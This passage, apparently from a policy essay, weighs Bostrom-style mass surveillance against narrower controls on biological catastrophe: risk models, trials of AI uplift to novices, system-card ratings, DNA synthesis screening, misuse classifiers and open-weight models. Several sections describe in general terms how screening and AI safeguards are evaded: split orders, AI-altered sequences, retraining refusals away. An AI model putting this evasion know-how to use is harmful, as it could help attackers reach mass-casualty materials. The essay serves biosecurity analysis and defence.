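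Using the single-check figures, the refusing state would flag 1,000 innocent people to find 10 attackers. With the harder technology, those 10 attackers together have a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. Whether the check is reasonable depends mostly on what happens to the people it flags. Many people would answer a few questions to remove a risk of that size, but imprisoning all 1,000 would certainly do them serious harm.

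Bostrom mentions two alternatives to locking suspects up. A government could bar them from the equipment and materials that an attack needs, or make only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the cameras and microphones of his High-tech Panopticon. Both would spare most people the worst intrusion. But the government would first have to list the people to restrict or monitor, and a list based on little information about each person would probably miss many of the dangerous ones. A list could work well where an attacker needs a rare skill or an unusual machine, since it could start with the people who have one.

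### How long civilization would last

The physician John Sotos has built a model of the same problem that adds time. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to know whether technologies that let individuals destroy civilization could explain why astronomers have found no signs of any other. Let N be the number of people or governments that control a means of ending civilization (Sotos writes E), and let P be the chance per year that any one of them uses it. The chance that civilization survives for y years is

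C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ny)

Setting this to one half gives the median survival time, which for small P is about 0.7/(N × P) years. Doubling either the number of capable people or each person's yearly chance of acting halves this time.

Sotos assumes that N and P stay constant, that everyone has the same P and acts independently, and that the first use always succeeds in ending civilization. He puts N at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise N, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical publications, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. These articles listed about 1.56 million different author names, almost 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles. He uses these counts as a rough guide to how many people could exploit some future technique, and does not suggest that these people could end civilization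 now.

If a new technique gave 10,000 people (N) the means, and each had a one in 10 million chance per year (P) of using it, the median survival time would be about 700 years. The risk would already reach 1 per cent after 10 years, which Sotos considers a short time for developing defences. If all 180,000 experienced authors had the means, the median would fall to about 39 years. If P were one in a billion instead, the median for those 180,000 people would be almost 3,900 years. The median depends equally on N and P, but Sotos estimated N by counting authors and assumed P.

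Using a single P for everybody also hides the people most likely to attack. Sotos points out that if someone learns the technique in order to end civilization, that person's P is 1 and the survival time drops to zero. People who publish on genetics mostly learned it for other reasons, so even an accurate estimate of their P would be a poor guide to the P of someone who took up the subject to kill. Sotos leaves open whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce P to zero.

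He also reports an earlier model by Cooper (2013), in which each of 10 billion people has a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper found that the population would take 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000. But the inputs imply about a thousand releases in the first year, so humanity must spend most of those 8,000 years as a small remnant of the original population.

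Sotos's formula can also estimate how long it would take for the refusing state to produce a successful attack. Suppose that Bostrom's one person in a million would act at some point in a fifty-year adult life. For an unmonitored state of 10 million people, the median wait for the first successful attack would be about three and a half years with the easy technology and about 35,000 years with the harder one. If no state monitored anyone, the median wait worldwide with the harder technology would be about 40 years. A wait of 35,000 years would leave time to develop better vaccines or air filters, so the case for forcing that state to comply would be weak unless attackers could easily move there.

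### How many people would attack

All these results scale with the size of the residual, and the evidence on it is thin. The peaceful record of people with relevant skills is only weak evidence that it is small. If all 180,000 of Sotos's experienced authors had been able to end civilization throughout the eight years he searched, and none had tried, that would be about 1.4 million person-years without an attack. By the usual statistical rule, this would exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about two in a million per person per year. Bostrom's guess, spread over fifty years, is a hundred times lower. In reality the authors had no such ability, so their record is even weaker evidence.

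Bostrom looks to computer crime for evidence about motives. Some malicious hackers have attacked cities' computer systems for ransom, and others seem to act from political conviction or curiosity. He thinks the number of people willing to use nuclear weapons is surely much smaller, so a count of hackers gives only a very loose upper limit. He also expects that one spectacular attack would give other people the idea. The residual could then grow while governments were trying to estimate it, although even one attack would be too many if it caused a pandemic that killed billions.

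Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who writes on global risks, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to who these people are. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he warns against treating the residual as a fixed list of people and says that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of the people in it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel illustrates how such radicalization could happen, but it isn't evidence of how common it is.

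If Ćirković is right, r differs between countries, and a free society that refuses surveillance may contain fewer attackers than a repressive one that accepts it. Heavy surveillance might also create attackers. Suppose r in the refusing state is a tenth of the average. With the easy technology, the state would still add one expected attack, a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe, and its neighbours would have almost as much reason to object as if its r were average. With the harder technology, it would add only a one in 10,000 chance, and a large country that monitored its people slightly less well than the others could easily pose a greater danger.

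## How close present technology comes

The harm the apocalyptic residual could do depends on its members' abilities as well as their number. No existing technology appears to be a Type-1 vulnerability. Biology comes closest, because a contagious disease can spread from one release to people the attacker never meets. AI has made some of the work easier, and since 2025 researchers have begun to measure how much.

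An attacker needs a design for the disease agent, the materials to make it, the practical skill to make it work, and a way to release it that reaches very large numbers of people. AI has made the design much easier. It may have somewhat reduced the skill needed, though the best trial so far found no significant effect. Materials and release are still obstacles, and there is much less evidence on whether AI helps with them.

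### Design

In 2025, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, made the first working viruses with complete genomes designed by an AI model. The viruses infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The team used Evo, a family of models that learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The team's template was a virus that scientists had isolated from the sewers of Paris in 1935 (Igiogbe, 2026, *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*).

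In August 2026, *Science* published what appears to be the formal version of the 2025 work, not a second advance. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the researchers built 285 of the designs and got 16 working viruses. Some of these killed bacteria better than the natural virus did, and a mixture of them worked on bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. The paper came with an article by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who want the law to require screening of orders for synthetic genetic material instead of leaving it to voluntary safeguards.

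About 94 per cent of the designs the team built did not work. The failure rate hardly mattered, because the researchers could make hundreds of designs and test which ones killed bacteria in the laboratory. Someone designing a human virus would have no comparable way to test whether it spread from person to person.

General-purpose chatbots help with a different part of the problem, understanding the biology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer exercises related to biosecurity. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison probably overstates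 how well the novices did relative to the experts. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of them.

Software agents built on these models can also do some of the design work. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at evading the screening of DNA orders.

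A better design tool matters less to an attacker who copies an existing disease. Copying could still kill a great many people, but it might not cause devastation in Bostrom's sense, for which the threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 6 per cent.

### Practical skill

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people learn only by doing laboratory work, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample free of contamination. If this knowledge is hard to learn from a screen, a novice could still be unable to make a biological weapon even with a chatbot that answers every question correctly.

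Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public test of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

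Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in general, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

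With only nine people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of finishing the core tasks by about 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. This estimate is relevant to *a*, the attacker's chance of success in the earlier formula, but even a factor of 2.35 is small compared with the uncertainty about *a*.

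A stronger reason for doubt is that the models have improved since. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. They looked at a task that begins with choosing DNA fragments, which can be done entirely on a computer. Only 29 people in the AI group had used the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of them (41 per cent) then succeeded at the bench. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people chose correctly, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

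Jia, Bostock and Mak, also of SecureBio, and their colleagues go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. The 41 per cent success rate partly supports them. But those 29 people had already done better than most of their group, worked in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped, and did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project.

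A more recent trial, described in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared two AI models. Reflection gave 20 novices five hours to plan, on paper, a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Half used its own model, Beam, and half used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The trial was too small to show which model was more dangerous, and it had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped. It does show that most of the novices could not produce a passable plan in five hours, even with a 2026 model.

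Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of 2026 models as large as the one in Boston, and predictions are a poor substitute. Before the Boston results were known, experts and skilled forecasters expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group to finish the core tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that someone who succeeds in the laboratory still faces other obstacles.

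### What the developers report

AI companies test their models for biological risk and publish the results in documents called system cards. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, its first product rated "high" for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). The rating means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could give such help.

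Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons capabilities. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team needs to develop a new weapon of this kind. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, though it finds this hard to judge with confidence, and concludes that the model falls short of CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reaches the same two conclusions.

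CB-1 requires much less than a Type-1 vulnerability, although the two sound similar. A model could significantly help a novice by raising the chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000, and nearly every attempt would still fail. CB-2 concerns what a well-resourced team could do, so a model that reached it would not necessarily let one person cause devastation.

The tests behind these ratings suggest that expertise still matters a great deal. When specialists guided Mythos 5.1, it produced catastrophic scenarios that they rated as largely feasible. When Anthropic asked some of its scientifically trained staff to design a new or enhanced agent, their plans were rated only marginally feasible. The model tended to be too optimistic, and some of its figures were guesses. People who knew enough to challenge it usually caught the errors. Others carried them forward, as a lone attacker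 without training probably would.

Progress since then has been steady. The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, describes an exercise in which teams used the model for 16 hours on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards, agrees that the model doesn't reach CB-2. He doubts that this kind of testing will give warning before a model does, and wants Anthropic to explain what score would have changed its conclusion. MCNAIR, in a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, asks for new tests and independent risk assessments. Both requests seem reasonable, since Anthropic decides how to rate its own models.

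The ratings determine which safeguards a company applies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Mythos is available to biomedical organisations by application. Strict filters also hinder honest scientists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they stopped too many harmless requests, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

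The filters on AI models let some dangerous information through. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 article from a Washington security organisation, reports that Anthropic has now documented its first cases of misuse that could support weapons development. In one case, Claude supplied the information because the research also had a legitimate purpose. A company's filters also do not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used.

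### Materials and release

The Boston trial provides little evidence about how hard it is to obtain materials, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of reagents. An attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention. The difficulty of doing so depends less on the science than on how carefully the companies that sell DNA and equipment check their customers. AI agents could weaken this barrier if they can get dangerous orders past the screening, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests.

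James Lewis, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that biological weapons are easy to create but hard to use, because they are unpredictable, difficult to deploy and "just as likely to turn around and infect the attacker". He says AI may make them more sophisticated but doesn't change the practical difficulties or the reasons not to use them. As evidence, he claims that nobody has ever used one except in a salad bar and a subway car.

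This history of biological attacks is incomplete. It mentions a salad bar, which refers to a 1984 attack in which a religious group in Oregon gave about 750 people food poisoning. But it omits the Japanese army's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and the anthrax that someone posted to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, acting alone. If the subway car refers to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack in Tokyo, the weapon was sarin, which is chemical, not biological.

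His two reasons also differ in strength. The risk of infecting oneself deters a government or a group with political aims, but not the apocalyptic residual. The practical difficulty applies to everyone, and is greatest for agents such as anthrax that do not pass from person to person, because the attacker has to deliver a dose to every victim. A contagious disease spreads by itself once established, so this barrier is lower for the weapon in Bostrom's example, although the attacker still could not be sure that the disease would spread.

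Harvard's Belfer Center published a more worried assessment in the same month. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) finds that capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to others, and concludes that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are lowering the barriers to misuse. This doesn't directly contradict Lewis, who already thinks the weapons are easy to make, because the report is mainly about who can make them. On that question the evidence suggests that Lewis concedes too much, since 144 of the 153 people in Boston failed to finish a simplified version of the work with a harmless virus. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues are probably right that the barriers are falling, but they can still be high enough to stop nearly everyone.

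### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of these barriers because the cult had advantages that a lone attacker lacks: a great deal of money, its own buildings, members with scientific training and several years to work. In the early 1990s it tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and it released the results several times in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these releases killed nobody. Its anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines and was essentially harmless to people.

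The cult had more success with sarin, which it used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway the following year. The attacks also injured thousands. The death toll was far below the millions that a single-user mass-casualty technology would make possible, and making the sarin took a team and a purpose-built plant.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed because the cult lacked the right materials and practical skill, and apparently also because of problems with release. A present-day chatbot could not have supplied a dangerous strain or done the laboratory work, but it might well have told the cult that its strain was harmless. A similar group today would therefore be more dangerous than Aum was, though how much more is a guess. The 2001 anthrax letters are a warning about a different threat, because a trained person with legitimate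 access to a laboratory already has the materials and the skill.

The police also had chances to stop the cult without watching the whole population. Neighbours complained about foul smells from one of its buildings in 1993, and by the end of 1994 investigators had found traces of sarin by-products near its main compound, months before the subway attack. But the police were not ready to act on this evidence against a registered religious organisation.

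### What this means for the demand for surveillance

For now, misuse can be prevented without continuous surveillance. An attacker who wants to start a pandemic still depends on materials, machines, services or providers that others can monitor. These chokepoints include the companies that make DNA, the laboratories, and to some extent the developers of the most capable AI models. While attackers depend on these chokepoints, the licensing democracy's rules can protect its neighbours, and other states have no good reason to demand cameras in its citizens' homes.

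Other states have good reason to demand controls at chokepoints, such as the screening of DNA orders. A state that lets suppliers decide whether to screen cannot defend this by appealing to privacy in the home, because screening places very little burden on ordinary people.

It is uncertain how long the dependence on chokepoints will last. The main laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and it tested only novices, although AI might bring trained people within reach of a weapon sooner. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a first-hand account of that trial, recommends repeating such studies about every six months and starting to pilot versions for experts. It adds that nobody yet knows whether these studies overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory. A state that relies on licences instead of surveillance has a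 particular interest in paying for these trials, since a sharp rise in the novices' success rate would be an early sign that its licences were no longer enough.

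## What kinds of monitoring could be required

Required monitoring could range from tracking one kind of purchase to tracking everything people do. Tracking a single kind of purchase would barely affect ordinary people, but it works only while attackers have to make that purchase. Broader monitoring would catch attackers who find another way, but everyone else would lose far more privacy.

### Orders for DNA

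In synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check the requested sequence and the customer before shipping. Software compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing, so no one examines them closely. If there is a match, an employee looks into the customer, for example by checking that the institution exists and that the person has published relevant research. The company then ships the order, refuses it or reports it.

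*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared DNA ordering with more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack and found none as promising. An order for pipettes isn't suspicious, because every biologist buys them, but very few people have a good reason to order a piece of smallpox DNA. Screening DNA orders is also cheap. Free software can check the sequences, and the paper cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy.

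In practice, screening often fails. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers placed orders in the name of a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members have promised to screen. IFP says that experts hotly debated the methods of a similar 2025 study, but that several unpublished tests, run with help from industry and governments, support its general conclusion. IFP staff also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to their shared office without being asked any questions.

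Many suppliers may not screen at all. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, but researchers interviewed in 15 African countries had encountered little or no screening. A supplier that screens pays for it and loses some customers to competitors that don't, while everyone benefits. Even a careful supplier usually judges each order by itself, so it may not notice a customer who splits a purchase among several companies. More recently, AI design tools have made it possible to alter a sequence so that it still works but no longer resembles anything in the database.

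### The rules so far

Until recently, almost all screening was voluntary. The main jurisdictions now differ widely.

| | Rule | Who has to follow it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who may buy only from certified suppliers | Loss of funding, and up to five years without any more |
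| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | None |
| China | No national rule | Nobody, though some large companies screen by choice | None |

The American policy is the most detailed. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify its customers, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software and send suppliers disguised dangerous orders. Flagged orders go straight to federal authorities such as the FBI, which matters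 because a customer turned away by one supplier can otherwise try another. A violation by one researcher can count against the whole university.

The policy applies to customers who receive federal money. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that these make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. But *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that roughly a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money, and the policy does not cover an individual paying with a credit card. Suppliers that serve both groups may decide to screen everyone, though nothing requires them to. This gap matters because a lone attacker is more likely to be a private customer than the holder of a federal grant.

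Two bills in Congress would make screening mandatory. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the first in January 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the second, introduced in August, as still in committee. If neither passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, they will have to be reintroduced. The bills have unusual support from the companies they would regulate. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which researchers, technologists and former White House officials signed in June, also calls for mandatory screening.

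Elsewhere the rules are weaker or unfinished. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the EU proposal, under which each member state would audit suppliers according to their risk, and a New Zealand bill that has stalled over an unrelated dispute about genetically modified organisms. British guidance is voluntary. It asks suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to renew the customer's details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In China, large companies such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen, but this is only modest reassurance given how the consortium's members did in the influenza test.

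Desktop synthesis machines could make all of these rules less useful, because a laboratory that prints its own DNA does not have to order it. The American policy requires new machines to stay locked until an approved screening program has cleared the job, with limited exceptions for offline use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on a report in *Science*, recounts Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointing out that this does nothing about the many machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy old machines back but does not require it. Gronvall adds that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. In the same report, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries about purchases that fall below the 50-nucleotide limit.

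### Whether one country's suppliers can undo the rest

IFP thinks screening can work even if some countries have no rules, because an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order. It compares screening to LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in some American cars that lets the police track them after a theft. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars did. In IFP's model, screening achieves almost nothing when few suppliers do it, improves quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent, and becomes a serious barrier at about 80 per cent.

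The comparison with car thieves is imperfect, because members of the apocalyptic residual who expect to die in the attack are not afraid of prison. They would still be afraid of failing, so an investigation has to follow the alarm. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. An attacker who chooses a supplier at random then has a 28 per cent chance of getting the material. If suppliers only refuse the order, the attacker can try again, and the chance rises to 63 per cent after three attempts. It stays at 28 per cent if the first alarm leads to an arrest. For the harder technology in the earlier table, if every attacker needs to order DNA, arrests at the first alarm would cut the chance of at least one attack in fifty years from 56 per cent to about 20 per cent, with no other monitoring. This is a large reduction for a measure that costs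 about a dollar a customer, but it is far from enough for a pathogen that could kill billions.

IFP's argument also depends on keeping attackers in doubt, and a refusing state removes much of that doubt. Once a government has publicly declined to require screening, an attacker knows where to look, although some suppliers there may screen anyway. IFP opposes publishing lists of companies that screen for the same reason. The effect on coverage depends on how many suppliers the refusing state has. China has about 33 per cent of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, the United States 25 per cent and the EU 11 per cent. If no Chinese company screened, at most about 67 per cent of companies worldwide would. A small country with two suppliers would hardly change the percentage, but those two would be enough for an attacker who knew they did not screen.

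Other states can reduce this problem without the refusing state's consent by controlling what their own residents buy. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could cover roughly half the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want access to that market. But this does not help against an attacker who lives in the refusing state and orders from a local company.

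### AI companies

An AI company that runs its models on its own computers is in a similar position to a DNA supplier, because it handles every request. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make this comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and want governments to give AI companies incentives to detect and stop malicious use.

The main tool for monitoring chatbots is a misuse classifier, a second model that reads the conversation and estimates how likely it is to concern something forbidden, such as making a pathogen more contagious. The system blocks the answer if the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. After repeated alarms, employees may read the stored conversation, close the account or contact the police. A chatbot company collects much more personal information than a DNA supplier does, because a year of conversations may include someone's illnesses, debts and marriage, while a DNA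 order reveals one professional interest.

A low threshold for blocking answers obstructs honest biologists, which is why Anthropic removed most of its biology blocks in August, but a high one lets more dangerous answers through. Classifiers also have trouble with questions that are harmless individually but dangerous together, and with people who have a legitimate reason to ask but conceal a harmful one.

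Checking identities avoids part of the difficulty. Because biomedical organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic can give a vaccine researcher an answer that it withholds from a stranger using Fable 5.2. But Anthropic has to know that the researcher is real and that no one else is using the account. Hendrycks and colleagues class training a model to refuse harmful requests as a "tame" problem, which has a clear test of success. They class validating customers' identities as a "wicked" problem, in which each solution tends to create new difficulties.

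Companies have also had to decide when to report users to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might do so if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Earlier that summer it had closed an account over violent content without telling the police, because it did not think the case met that standard. In February 2026 the account's owner killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. An imminence test works even less well for biological attacks, because someone who spends months learning to grow viruses may never write anything that sounds like a threat. The American rule for DNA, under which the authorities hear about flagged orders, would suit such cases better, but applying it to conversations would send the police a huge number of innocent ones.

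If one state let its AI companies operate without such checks, people in other countries could use those companies' services over the internet. Other governments could block the services, but determined users could get around the blocks. But each service would at least have records and an owner who could shut it down.

### Why open-weight models escape

Anyone who has an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on private hardware. The developer never sees these users' questions, so it cannot classify them, and it has no logs or accounts to inspect. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, often for little money. The developer cannot recall the model, because copies remain on other people's computers after the original download page is gone.

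In the formula for the expected number of attacks, a state that declines to monitor its people adds its own attackers to the total, whereas a state that allows the release of a dangerous open-weight model raises *a*, the chance that an attacker succeeds, in every country. For the harder technology, with 99.9 per cent reliable monitoring everywhere, the expected number of attacks is 0.00082. A state of 10 million people that stops monitoring adds 0.001. A model that made every attacker ten times as likely to succeed would add about 0.0074, even if everyone in the country that released it was under perfect surveillance.

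The tenfold figure is only an illustration. It is well above anything the Boston trial suggested for novices using 2025 models, and most open-weight models give an attacker no advantage worth worrying about. Openness also lets outside researchers study a model and hospitals run one without sending patients' records to a company. These are reasons to test models before release and hold back only the dangerous ones. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This protects better than training a model to refuse, because users can train the refusals away, but someone who has the missing material can still train the model on it.

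A rule of this kind would apply to a few dozen developers and would not monitor private citizens, so a state could not cite the privacy of the home as a reason to refuse it. The state might argue that publishing model weights is a form of free expression, or that the rule would harm its industry. Harm to industry would be a poor justification to give people in other countries who faced a greater risk because of the refusal.

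Hendrycks and colleagues propose two further controls that do not depend on the developer's goodwill. Governments would track high-end AI chips, much as they track uranium, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. They would also press companies to guard their model weights, since a stolen model, like a published one, can be run without monitoring. Chip tracking could slow a small group trying to train a powerful model. It would do much less to stop a person from running a finished model, because that takes far less hardware.

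### Laboratories and the people in them

Laboratory licences cover things that DNA orders don't show, such as who has access to stored samples of natural viruses. Bostrom suggests tracking important materials and equipment, monitoring scientists at work in some laboratories, and making it easier for whistleblowers to report a colleague.

The United States already licenses some work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that wants to keep any of several dozen listed agents has to register with the government, keep an inventory and accept inspections. The FBI checks the criminal, immigration and other records of everyone who will have access. Although the authorities collect a lot of information about these people, they chose the work and know about the checks. The authorities act if they find a disqualifying record or learn that a vial is missing.

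Licensing does little about someone the laboratory already trusts, such as the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. It also misses people who never apply. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents found near Las Vegas, a discovery that led to calls for tighter biosecurity. Licence inspectors visit licensed premises, so finding unlicensed ones takes ordinary police work, tips from landlords and neighbours, or suppliers who notice an odd customer. Licensing based on an official list of pathogens would also miss a newly designed one.

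People who had failed a background check elsewhere could find laboratory work and gain experience in a state without licences. This gap would be smaller than it is for AI, because an attacker would have to move there, get a job and stay for some time, all of which leave traces. Among countries without rules, those with many advanced virology laboratories would pose a greater danger than those with none.

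### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes the widest form of monitoring in a short piece of fiction. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If the activity looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to give the camera a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

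The system automatically blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Other software and officials watch the officers for abuse. Encryption would not protect anyone from the system, because the cameras would record whatever a person typed or read.

Bostrom estimates that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year, a little over two-fifths of what governments spent on their armed forces in 2024. He thinks the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. He doesn't itemise the $140, which would have to cover the device, transmission, storage, analysis and staff at 1.6 cents per person per hour.

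The number of staff needed would depend on how often the software raised an alarm. If it flagged one person in 10,000 each day and an officer spent ten minutes on each, about 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could cover the whole world. If it flagged one person in 100, the world would need 1.7 million. Either would be affordable. Recognising an attack in preparation would be harder. Software could probably learn to spot someone placing a piece of metal between two sheets of glass and connecting a battery, as in the "easy nukes" scenario. But a person growing a virus for a vaccine makes much the same movements as a person growing one for a weapon, so the tag would reveal little about a trained biologist's intentions unless the system could also identify what was in the dish. Against a biological attack, which looks like the most realistic threat today, the tag might therefore add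 less protection to laboratory licences and DNA screening than such extensive monitoring would suggest.

If one country refuses the tags, the system misses everyone who lives or moves there. Neighbouring states could tag each visitor at the border, but they could not learn what the visitor had prepared at home. They would have the most expensive and intrusive form of monitoring and still be exposed to an infectious disease from the one country without it.

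### Designs that reveal less

Some of the conflict between safety and privacy comes from collecting more information than the task needs. Bostrom mentions "structured transparency", in which each official sees only the information a decision requires and the system operates only if several independent parties agree. People have taken this idea furthest in DNA screening.

SecureDNA, a free screening system based in Switzerland, deals with two secrets at once. A drug company does not want outsiders to read its orders, and nobody wants to publish a list of the most dangerous sequences. The method it uses works roughly as follows:

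1. The supplier's computer cuts the order into short pieces and converts each piece, x, into a number, H(x).
2. It raises this number to a random secret power, r, which disguises it, and sends the result, H(x)^r, to a group of separate servers.
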